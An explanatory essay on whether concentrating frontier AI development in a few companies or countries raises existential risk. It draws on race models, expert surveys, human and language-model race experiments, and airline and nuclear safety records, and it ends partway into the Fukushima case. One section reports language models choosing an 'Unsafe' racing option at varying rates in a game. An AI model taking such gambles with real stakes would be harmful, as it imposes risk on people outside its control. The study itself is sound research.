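# Does concentrating AI development in a few companies and countries raise existential risk?

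## The claim, and who builds frontier AI today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Building one takes more computing power than most organizations can pay for, and a handful of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, produce the leading systems. These frontier developers decide when to train a more powerful model, how much to test it and when to release it. Some people who study AI think concentration, meaning control of frontier AI by few companies or countries, makes a worldwide disaster more likely. Others expect more danger if many companies or countries build it.

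An existential risk threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It is worse than a catastrophic risk, which *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), defines as one that harms about a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible. Three routes to existential disaster matter here. Developers could fail at alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and so lose control of a capable system. People could misuse AI, for example to design a pathogen. Or a small group could use AI to seize power and never give it up.

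The claim about concentration is that a few unchecked developers will take too little care to prevent loss of control and misuse. Seizure of power is a separate danger of concentration, since a group could handle its AI with perfect care and still use it to rule everyone else. This concern applies most to plans to combine work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, into one project.

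### Two chains of argument

The case against concentration is that the few actors who control frontier AI take fewer precautions than the world would choose. If one of their systems caused a worldwide disaster, people everywhere would be harmed, and the company responsible would suffer only a small fraction of that harm. Outsiders also have no reliable way to see what the company is doing or to stop it.

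An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker, and it leads companies to neglect precautions that would benefit the world. Suppose a precaution costs a company *c* and lowers the probability of a disaster by *p*, and the disaster would do harm *D* to the world. The world gains from the precaution if *pD* exceeds *c*. The company would bear only a share *s* of the harm, so it gains only if *spD* exceeds *c*, and it will skip any precaution that costs between *spD* and *pD*. To use invented numbers, cutting the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 billion to the world. A company that would bear a thousandth of the loss values that precaution at $100 million, so it will not pay $1 billion for it.

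This reasoning still partly holds for extinction, even though the company's executives would die too. An executive who considers only her own life and her family's ignores about eight billion other people. She may also accept a gamble that they would refuse, because she stands to gain far more if it succeeds.

This arithmetic does not depend on there being few developers. A company that is one of fifty would bear no larger a share of a global disaster than a company that is one of five. The argument against concentration therefore depends heavily on its third link, the lack of outside checks. A few very large companies may have the money and expertise to achieve regulatory capture, in which a regulator or law comes to serve the industry it is meant to restrain. Their customers may have no other supplier, and people in other countries cannot vote on the laws that govern these companies.

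The opposing chain starts from rivalry. With more developers, each has more reason to fear that another will overtake it while it is still testing. Delay puts a developer at a greater disadvantage, so *c* goes up, and rivals may cut precautions in turn in a race to the bottom. Dangerous capabilities also spread further, especially through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Each additional developer also adds another chance of a reckless act. If five developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one would is about 5%. With fifty developers, it is nearly 40%. Even if all the developers mean well, they face what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of many actors can take a risky step alone, so the most optimistic one decides for everyone.

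That sum assumes that developers fail independently, which is doubtful. Several systems can fail together because they share a supplier, a method or a mistake, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If fifty developers all trust the same faulty test, neither their risks of disaster nor their safeguards are independent. Rivalry can also raise standards, and may lead to a race to the top if customers, staff or regulators reward safety.

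Going from fifty developers to five might both make caution less of a competitive disadvantage and weaken the outside checks on each developer. The dispute is over which effect is larger. Game theorists have modeled the first effect as a race between developers.

### Companies, countries and the people in charge

Control of AI development can be concentrated in a few companies, a few countries, or a few people within each company. These do not always occur together. A country could have dozens of developers and still leave the rest of the world without a say, and one person can make the decisions at a company with thousands of employees.

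Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI capabilities and hardware, publishes an index that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. The table gives leading companies' best scores as of late June 2026. The last column gives Epoch's median estimates of the computing power that five American developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip.

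| Company | Country | Best-scoring model | Index score | Computing power (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 1.74 million |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 1.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 1.58 million |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 1.00 million |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | no estimate |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | no estimate |
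| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | no estimate |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | no estimate |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 0.62 million |

The computing power estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) are rough. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, so OpenAI may not have been ahead. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, which would be a little over a third of the world total if that is 17.1 million, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates. Epoch AI also thinks the five's combined share is probably under half.

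Fewer companies own AI computing power than use it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use, partly from competitors. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated, as one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

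The price of staying in this group is rising fast. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A newcomer would need money on that scale before earning anything from a frontier model.

The size of the American lead over China depends on the measure. The United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and China 24.2%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The American position is stronger at the frontier, where Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every model since 2023, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average and never by less than four. Those figures run to December 2025, but the gap looks similar in later data. Alibaba's best model, released in May 2026, scores about as well as one that Google released six months earlier. The United States also leads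 in hardware. In May 2025 it held about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China held 15%, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Concentration inside companies is harder to measure, but one person who benefits from it has expressed unease. Aman Gupta reported in the Indian newspaper *Mint* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast recorded in February 2026 that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI. Amodei said it had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident," and that who ends up leading these companies is somewhat random. He was talking mainly about economic power, so this is not an admission that his company neglects safety. But he also said that governments had failed to act because the public did not know the risks, which is close to the complaint about missing outside checks.

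### A concentrated frontier that is still a race

An industry with few companies can still be competitive. GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Their leads lasted a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

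The count tracks changes in the leading model, which are not always changes in the leading company. Of the six longest leads that Epoch AI lists, three ended when OpenAI replaced its own model: o1 succeeded o1-mini, GPT-5 succeeded o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro succeeded GPT-5. The other three ended when a rival company took the lead. Epoch also counts even the smallest increase in the top score as a change of leader. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.3 points apart, with margins of error more than ten points wide. A stricter count would show fewer changes of leader, but such a narrow gap is also a sign of close competition.

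People who defend concentration as a way to avoid racing have to explain why so few companies race so hard, while people who blame it for the companies' shortcomings have to rule out competition as the cause. Grey and Segerie reproduce grades from the summer 2025 edition of an AI safety index, which scored seven developers on their plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic came first, but no company did better than a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek scored zero. So precautions were weak at all seven, and weaker at some of the companies that were behind. We can't infer from these grades how a field of fifty developers would have done.

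### Who holds which view

*Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022) made an early case for spreading control of AI. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, who wrote it, worked for Algovera, which funds decentralized AI projects. They objected that a few for-profit companies were settling moral questions for everyone. In their example, a 2018 petition by 4,000 Google employees persuaded management to give up a military contract, but management could reverse the decision at any time because the employees had no voting power. They proposed organizations whose members would vote on which AI projects to fund and who may use the results. These organizations would run on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter, and would also use it to keep a permanent record of accidents.

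Their list of drawbacks is unusually frank for a paper with a commercial interest. A group of bad actors could buy enough voting rights to take over. If the members had to vote on a dangerous discovery, any of them might leak it. Large groups also fail to agree on problems with big externalities even when solutions exist, as with climate change. This last drawback is serious because the argument against concentration is itself about a global externality, so giving more people a vote helps only if they can act together.

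The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a different concern about relying on a few models. When one model underlies applications in healthcare, finance and education, a single fault can spread to all of them. Having more developers would help less than one might hope, because separately built models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses.

Many researchers think rivalry is the problem. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a literature review, finds broad agreement in papers on racing that competition undermines precautions. The main disagreement is about whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, depends on such cooperation because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

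In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI could lead to disaster dated October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write that "neither pattern is automatically safe," referring to concentrated access and wide diffusion. In their account, safety depends on whether anyone can hold the decision-makers to account, contest their decisions and limit their authority. They add that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable products can change the incentives. They also ask people who fear concentration to explain how a few companies' influence turns harmful and why every means of correcting it would fail.

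### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) estimates both dangers. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's scores and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm within five years. The top level, "catastrophic," meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming practical, cost-effective countermeasures.

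With no new countermeasures, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 18.0% for power centralization and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, the survey's name for racing. The 95% intervals, 12.1 to 24.8 and 12.0 to 21.6, overlap so much that the difference is not meaningful. With countermeasures, the estimate falls to 11% for power centralization and 7% for racing. Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with higher ratings have more room to fall, but that can't explain this gap, because power centralization started higher and fell less. More likely, the experts thought racing was easier to curb than entrenched power, though the survey had no question comparing the two.

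These numbers are less direct evidence on the dispute than they seem. Saeri and colleagues defined power centralization as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, causing inequality. That is closer to seizure of power than to neglect of safety, and nobody asked the experts whether fewer developers would be more careful. The survey's threshold for a catastrophe is also far below the level of an existential catastrophe. In tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, forecasters put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

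The survey gives some support to the idea that developers escape much of the harm they could cause. On a five-point scale of vulnerability, the experts typically gave AI users and the general public a 4 or 5, developers a 3 or 4, and the companies that supply computing power and data a 2. They also named developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, as the parties most responsible for prevention. Saeri and colleagues call this a moral hazard and trace it partly to competition. A developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the losses directly, while society at large gets the benefit.

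## A model of the race: does having fewer developers make AI safer?

The case for having few developers depends on the claim that a developer takes fewer precautions when it has more rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this claim that can be worked through by hand, and researchers who study AI races still cite it. In the model, adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. The model leaves out the externality that worries critics of concentration.

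### How the race works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with all values equally likely. Each team then chooses its level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. (In the earlier arithmetic, *c* and *s* stood for a cost and a share of harm.) A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

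The maximum µ measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by dropping all its precautions while the other team stays fully cautious. If µ is 10, dropping precautions seldom changes who wins.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

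Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so we can look for a Nash equilibrium in which they all choose the same *s*. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Since the teams are equally safe and equally likely to be the most capable, each wins with probability 1/*n*.

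Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This has two effects:

- The team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *e* to the team if the AI works, which has probability *s*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ.
- The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now higher by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

If the gain is larger, every team will cut its precautions, and if the loss is larger, every team will add to them. They settle where *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

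*s* = µ/(*en*).

This holds as long as µ is less than *en*. If µ is higher, cutting corners never pays and every team chooses complete safety.

With *e* = 1 and µ = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose *s* = 1/5, so the risk is 80%. A team in a field of five has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. At any given level of safety, it gains as much from a small cut in safety as a team in a field of two does.

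Only the product *en* appears in the formula, so reducing enmity works as well as reducing the number of teams. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as safe as two teams with an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust between teams as well as encouraging them to merge.

### When more teams lower the risk

The exception is when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team then expects to win and has little reason to take risks, so only weak teams cut corners. In equilibrium, the most capable team always wins, and a team takes full precautions if its capability is at least *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. Below that threshold, its safety is its capability divided by the threshold.

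If *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, the threshold with two teams is 1.5, so a team cuts corners only if its capability is in the bottom quarter of the range. The more capable team wins, so the winner is unsafe only if both teams are in the bottom quarter, which has a 1 in 16 chance. The risk of disaster in those cases averages one in three, so the total risk is about 2.1%.

With five teams the threshold rises to 3, and any given team is more likely to cut corners. But the winner is unsafe only if all five are in the bottom half of the range, which has a 1 in 32 chance. The best of five weak teams also tends to be fairly close to the threshold, so the risk in those cases averages 1 in 6. The overall risk is about 0.5%, a quarter of the risk with two teams.

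The table shows results from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for races with more teams. The last column covers their remaining case, in which every team knows every team's capability and the leader cuts corners only if the second-best team is close behind.

| Number of teams | No capabilities known (*e* = 1, µ = 1) | Own capability known (*e* = 0.5, µ = 6) | All capabilities known (*e* = 0.5, µ = 6) |
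|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 80% | 0.5% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 90% | 3.8% | 33% |
| 50 | 98% | 77% | 77% |

Even at these values of *e* and µ, the risk is higher with ten teams than with two, and with fifty it is very high. More enmity can also remove the exception, unless skill matters enough to make up for it. If *e* is 1 and µ is still 6, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 3.7% to 6.7%. If *e* is 1 and µ is 10, the same change lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

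The exception does not fit frontier AI very well. Developers publish benchmark scores, and organizations such as Epoch AI rank their models, so each company has a good idea of how close its rivals are. That is more like the last column, where every added team raises the risk. But companies keep their unreleased models private, so frontier AI falls somewhere between the two cases.

### A developer with no rival

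With a single team, the derivation no longer applies because there is no other team to overtake. Lowering safety would only add risk, so the team chooses *s* = 1 and the chance of disaster is zero. Taken at face value, this is a strong argument for a monopoly.

However, the result follows from what the model assumes about precautions and disasters. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, which doesn't matter to a team without rivals, while a disaster destroys everything the team values. Such a team has no reason to risk a disaster, even if it ignores the harm to other people. Real precautions also cost money and delay revenue, and a company has less reason to pay for them when much of the harm from a disaster would fall on others.

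Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer with no competitors can spend 10 to cut the chance of a loss of 1,000 from 5% to 1%. This reduces the world's expected loss by 40, but a developer that bears a tenth of the loss saves only 4, so it won't spend the 10. It would have to bear more than a quarter of the loss for the precaution to be worth the money.

Suppose the developer has a rival, and the delay would cost it 35 in lost business. The precaution now costs the developer 45, although the 35 is no loss to the world if the rival gets the business. Removing the rival would bring the cost back to 10, still more than the developer's benefit of 4. Making the developer liable for the whole loss would raise its benefit to 40, still less than the cost of 45. In this example, the precaution is worthwhile for the developer only if both changes are made.

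*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) treats development as risky even when only one company does it. In the model, two companies keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. Further development raises a company's profits but also risks a disaster that would end all profits permanently. A monopolist ignores the harm a disaster would do to anyone else and continues for as long as the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the risk. If another month of work would raise all its future profits by 3% and carried a 2% chance of disaster, the monopolist would go ahead.

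Two rivals never stop before a monopolist would, and they may go further, so this model also gives some support to having fewer developers. How much further they go depends on what they can see of each other's progress. If each company learns at once when the other has stopped, neither will go past the point where further progress would not benefit it even if its rival had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh found that this point is close to where a monopolist would stop in several versions of the model. They add that the limit also holds for more than two companies, provided that each can see the others stop. When companies can see each other stop and the limit is close to the monopolist's stopping point, removing competitors would make little difference to how dangerous the technology became.

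Another recent model gives more support to the case for fewer developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of doom goes up. Beyond a critical market size, companies race even though they would expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. But the economists claim only that consolidation can improve welfare "in some environments."

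### When regulation helps

Regulation, like merging companies, can calm a race. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied when a regulator should step in. In their model, teams work through a series of rounds toward a large prize. A team that ignores safety moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. Han and colleagues simulated a population of teams that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most, rather than calculating an equilibrium.

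Suppose the prize is near and unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast. If two teams both ignore safety, they reach the prize sooner and earn 1.5 times as much per round, but they risk a setback in which they lose everything. Both are better off playing safe if that risk is above one in three.

Safe play spreads through the population only if the risk of a setback is above 78%. A safe team gets half the prize on average against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one. If teams meet both kinds equally often, an unsafe team wins three times as much as a safe team and does so 1.5 times as fast, for an advantage of 4.5 to 1. The chance of avoiding a setback must be below 1 in 4.5 to offset that advantage.

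At risks between 33% and 78%, teams would do better if all were safe, but they end up unsafe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think regulation helps there. Above 78%, teams are safe without regulation. Below 33%, Han and colleagues consider regulation harmful because it slows progress that is worth the risk. With five teams, the dilemma zone stretches from 33% to 94%, since a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. This result favors having fewer teams, but it also means that regulation becomes useful over a wider range of risks as the field grows.

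Han and colleagues give different advice when the prize is far away. Earnings from each round then matter more than winning, safe strategies do better, and under some conditions the researchers would encourage more risk-taking.

These conclusions leave out harm to the public, because Han and colleagues define social welfare as the average payoff of the teams in the race. By that standard, regulation does harm when an unsafe team has a 30% chance of disaster. Few people would agree if the disaster could kill millions of bystanders. Han and colleagues also tried spreading the loss to rival teams, though not to the public, and the thresholds for a short race did not change. Counting harm to the public would make the range of risks that justify regulation much wider than in their model.

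### When two companies hold back on their own

Developers might also slow down without a regulator. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He said he thought so, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*). In September, after Amodei published his call to pace the frontier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* under what conditions two profit-seeking companies could slow down without government help.

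Each company in the model can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed. A disaster is possible only when the more capable company is ahead of safety research, and it would end both companies' profits. Pacing means that the companies advance together, no faster than safety research does.

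Some invented figures make the results easier to follow. Suppose that a year of full-speed work raises a company's profits by 40% and its rival's work lowers them by 20%. Safety research moves at half of full speed, and the risk from being ahead of it is constant. Racing then gives each company an extra half-year of progress every year compared with pacing. If both race, that is worth 20% to each company from its own progress, minus 10% because of its rival's, for a net gain of 10%. Their choices then depend on the yearly risk of disaster:

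- **Below 10%,** both companies earn more by racing than by pacing. Lasting restraint is impossible, because either company can do better by speeding up.
- **Between 10% and 20%,** both would prefer to pace. But a company that slows down alone gives up the full 20%, since its rival keeps going. Each will pace if it expects the other to, and race if it expects a race.
- **Above 20%,** slowing down pays even against a rival that never does, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

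In the general formula, the two thresholds are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, α is the profit growth from a company's own progress, and β is the loss from its rival's progress. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, which makes pacing easier. Even above the upper threshold, the leader keeps racing if safety research has fallen far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would cost too much.

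The lower threshold is alarming because, with these figures, two rational companies would race at a 9% yearly risk of a disaster that would destroy them both. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, and they point out that restraint would be easier if companies also considered harm to society. So even two developers, the fewest that can race, could take risks that the public would not accept.

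In the middle range, whether pacing can last depends on what the companies know about each other. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a model, it could race in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed. With a lag of one year between development and release, and safety research at half speed, that lead would be worth half a year of full-speed work. If the lag is long enough, the temptation to race in secret makes pacing unsustainable. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that pacing could be possible in more cases if outside evaluators worked inside the companies and reported on unreleased models.

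This seems to contradict the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the risk was lowest when the teams had no information. But teams in that model choose their safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. In the later model, companies can see and respond to each other's moves, so they can make their own restraint depend on their rivals'. This is closer to the real industry, where developers make decisions about speed and safety repeatedly. More visibility may not always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, a company that can quickly detect a rival's stop may prefer to let the rival stop first, and at intermediate levels of trust this can undermine an agreement to stop early.

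### What people did when they played the game

These predictions assume rational or imitative players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave by having about 340 participants race in pairs. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, working with the same two researchers, then had language models play the game (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026).

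In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned at least 2 points right away, while Safe earned at most 1. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so nobody could plan for the last round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the players split them if they tied. A winner then faced a chance of losing everything, which grew with the share of rounds they had played Unsafe. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser kept the points from each round and faced no such risk.

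People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A person's appetite for risk, measured separately, also did not predict how often that person chose Unsafe.

With its standard settings, an evolutionary model of the same game predicts that Unsafe choices fall from 98% to about 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the human results only by assuming that players choose much more randomly. Precise thresholds such as Han and colleagues' 78% therefore deserve little trust as forecasts of what people will do.

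An opponent's last move did predict people's choices. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just done so, which fits the idea of a race to the bottom. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

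Every race in this experiment had two players, so the results don't show whether five would have been more reckless. They do suggest that reducing the number of developers to two would not be enough to make the remaining ones careful.

### Language models and larger groups

Pham and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of the number of developers. They first had each of seven language models play the two-player game against copies of itself. The share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 was at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%, close to the human figure. Each model's strategies also varied much less than people's, which covered nearly the whole range.

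They then ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16% of decisions with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the group grew, and the choice of model mattered far more than the number of players.

These results provide little evidence about whether fewer developers would be safer. Pham and colleagues had to change the payoffs in each round when they added players, so they could not isolate the effect of group size. They also ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, and no matching races with two players.

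It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Describing a company's executive in the instructions as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the results depend so much on how the instructions are worded, they are poor evidence of how a company's board would behave.

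The human experiment avoids that problem, but it also leaves out much of what matters to a real developer. An Unsafe move could lower the other player's points or take the prize away, but a setback hit only the player who took the risk, so the game had no disaster that harmed everyone. Players also knew the maximum risk exactly, while AI developers disagree about whether the risk is negligible or enormous. These differences could make real companies more reckless than the players. But companies can also negotiate with each other, and their customers, employees and regulators may punish carelessness.

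The games show that competition can lead people to take risks even when they aren't unusually willing to take them. They can't show how strong that pressure is once regulators and customers push back. Evidence on that would come from industries with long safety records, such as airlines and nuclear power.

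## Airlines and nuclear plants: market structure and safety in older industries

Evidence from the AI market itself is thin. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by 96 experts, found little research on predicting or preventing the failures that could follow when many industries rely on the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, but this describes their incentives and doesn't measure what they spend. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but evidence on how well these work in the long run is limited.

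Airlines and nuclear plants have decades of safety records, and American companies in both industries faced more competition after governments deregulated prices. Economists have used the records to study whether this affected safety.

### Airline profits and accidents

Competition could make flying more dangerous by lowering airlines' profits so much that they cut back on maintenance and training. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) tested one part of this argument, that low profits lead to more accidents. Her data covered 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and included nearly 1,000 accidents. She counted events that involved a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, which airlines could hardly hide.

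Rose estimated how an airline's accident rate per departure depended on its operating margin, which is profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue. She used the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits. She also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected every airline.

An airline whose profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Good managers might also make an airline both profitable and safe, which would produce the same pattern even if profits had no effect on safety. To check this, Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average,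 and found a stronger link, estimated more precisely.

The link seems to come mainly from smaller airlines. Rose's estimates imply that the same rise in margin would cut their accidents by roughly 15 to 20%, but she found no clear effect for the largest airlines. From the accident data alone, she could not rule out that airlines of all sizes respond alike. Data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 did show a difference, although airlines may not report every incident. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, may watch them more closely. If AI companies behave similarly, developers that are short of money are the most likely to cut precautions.

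These results don't show that competition itself causes accidents. Rose found no rise in accident risk after the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978. She also cautioned that her findings were not an argument for or against deregulation, because judging deregulation would require knowing how it had changed profits and whether airlines had spent the right amount on safety beforehand.

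*BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* (BYU News) describes a later analysis by Madsen of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, which complicates the link between profits and safety. Airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. This may be because managers who are close to a target trim safety spending to reach it, perhaps without quite realizing it. An AI company trying to meet a release date or a revenue target could do the same, however many rivals it has.

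### Nuclear plants in a competitive market

The American nuclear industry offers something closer to an experiment. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. The new owners had to sell power at market prices, while regulators still set prices for the utilities that kept their reactors. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

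Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at those they kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any improvement that all the reactors shared, such as from better technology. She found that the sold reactors became safer after the sales, with fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events," which are unplanned shutdowns or power changes that point to a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. The sold reactors generated more electricity, so the new owners had not made them safer by running them less.

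The improvement may have been smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. They found a smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Critics of the sales had feared that they would make reactors less safe, but even Lei and Tsai found no sign of this.

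Hausman (2014) explained on a London School of Economics blog why competition might have improved safety. A nuclear plant costs little to run once it is built, so each day of operation in a competitive market earned its owner a large profit. A safety problem that closed the plant would therefore cost the owner far more than the repairs. Utilities outside these markets had less to lose from a shutdown because regulators let them set prices high enough to cover their costs.

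This incentive depends on a safety regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Hausman thought her result might not hold under weaker regulation, or for a plant about to close, which would have no future profits to protect. She also wrote that limits on owners' liability for a catastrophe leave them too little reason to prevent one.

Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that reactor ownership became more concentrated as the market became more competitive. Few utilities had owned more than one or two reactors, but after the sales the three largest companies controlled a third of the country's nuclear capacity. The owners were large companies under market pressure, as today's frontier developers are. The lack of any clear deterioration in safety therefore counts against the view that market pressure must erode it. But because competition and concentration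 rose together, the sales can't show whether having fewer owners helped or hurt.

### A monopoly with a weak overseer

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had no competitors for household customers in the Tokyo region when an earthquake and tsunami struck its Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. The plant lost its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an inquiry, which published *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* in 2012.

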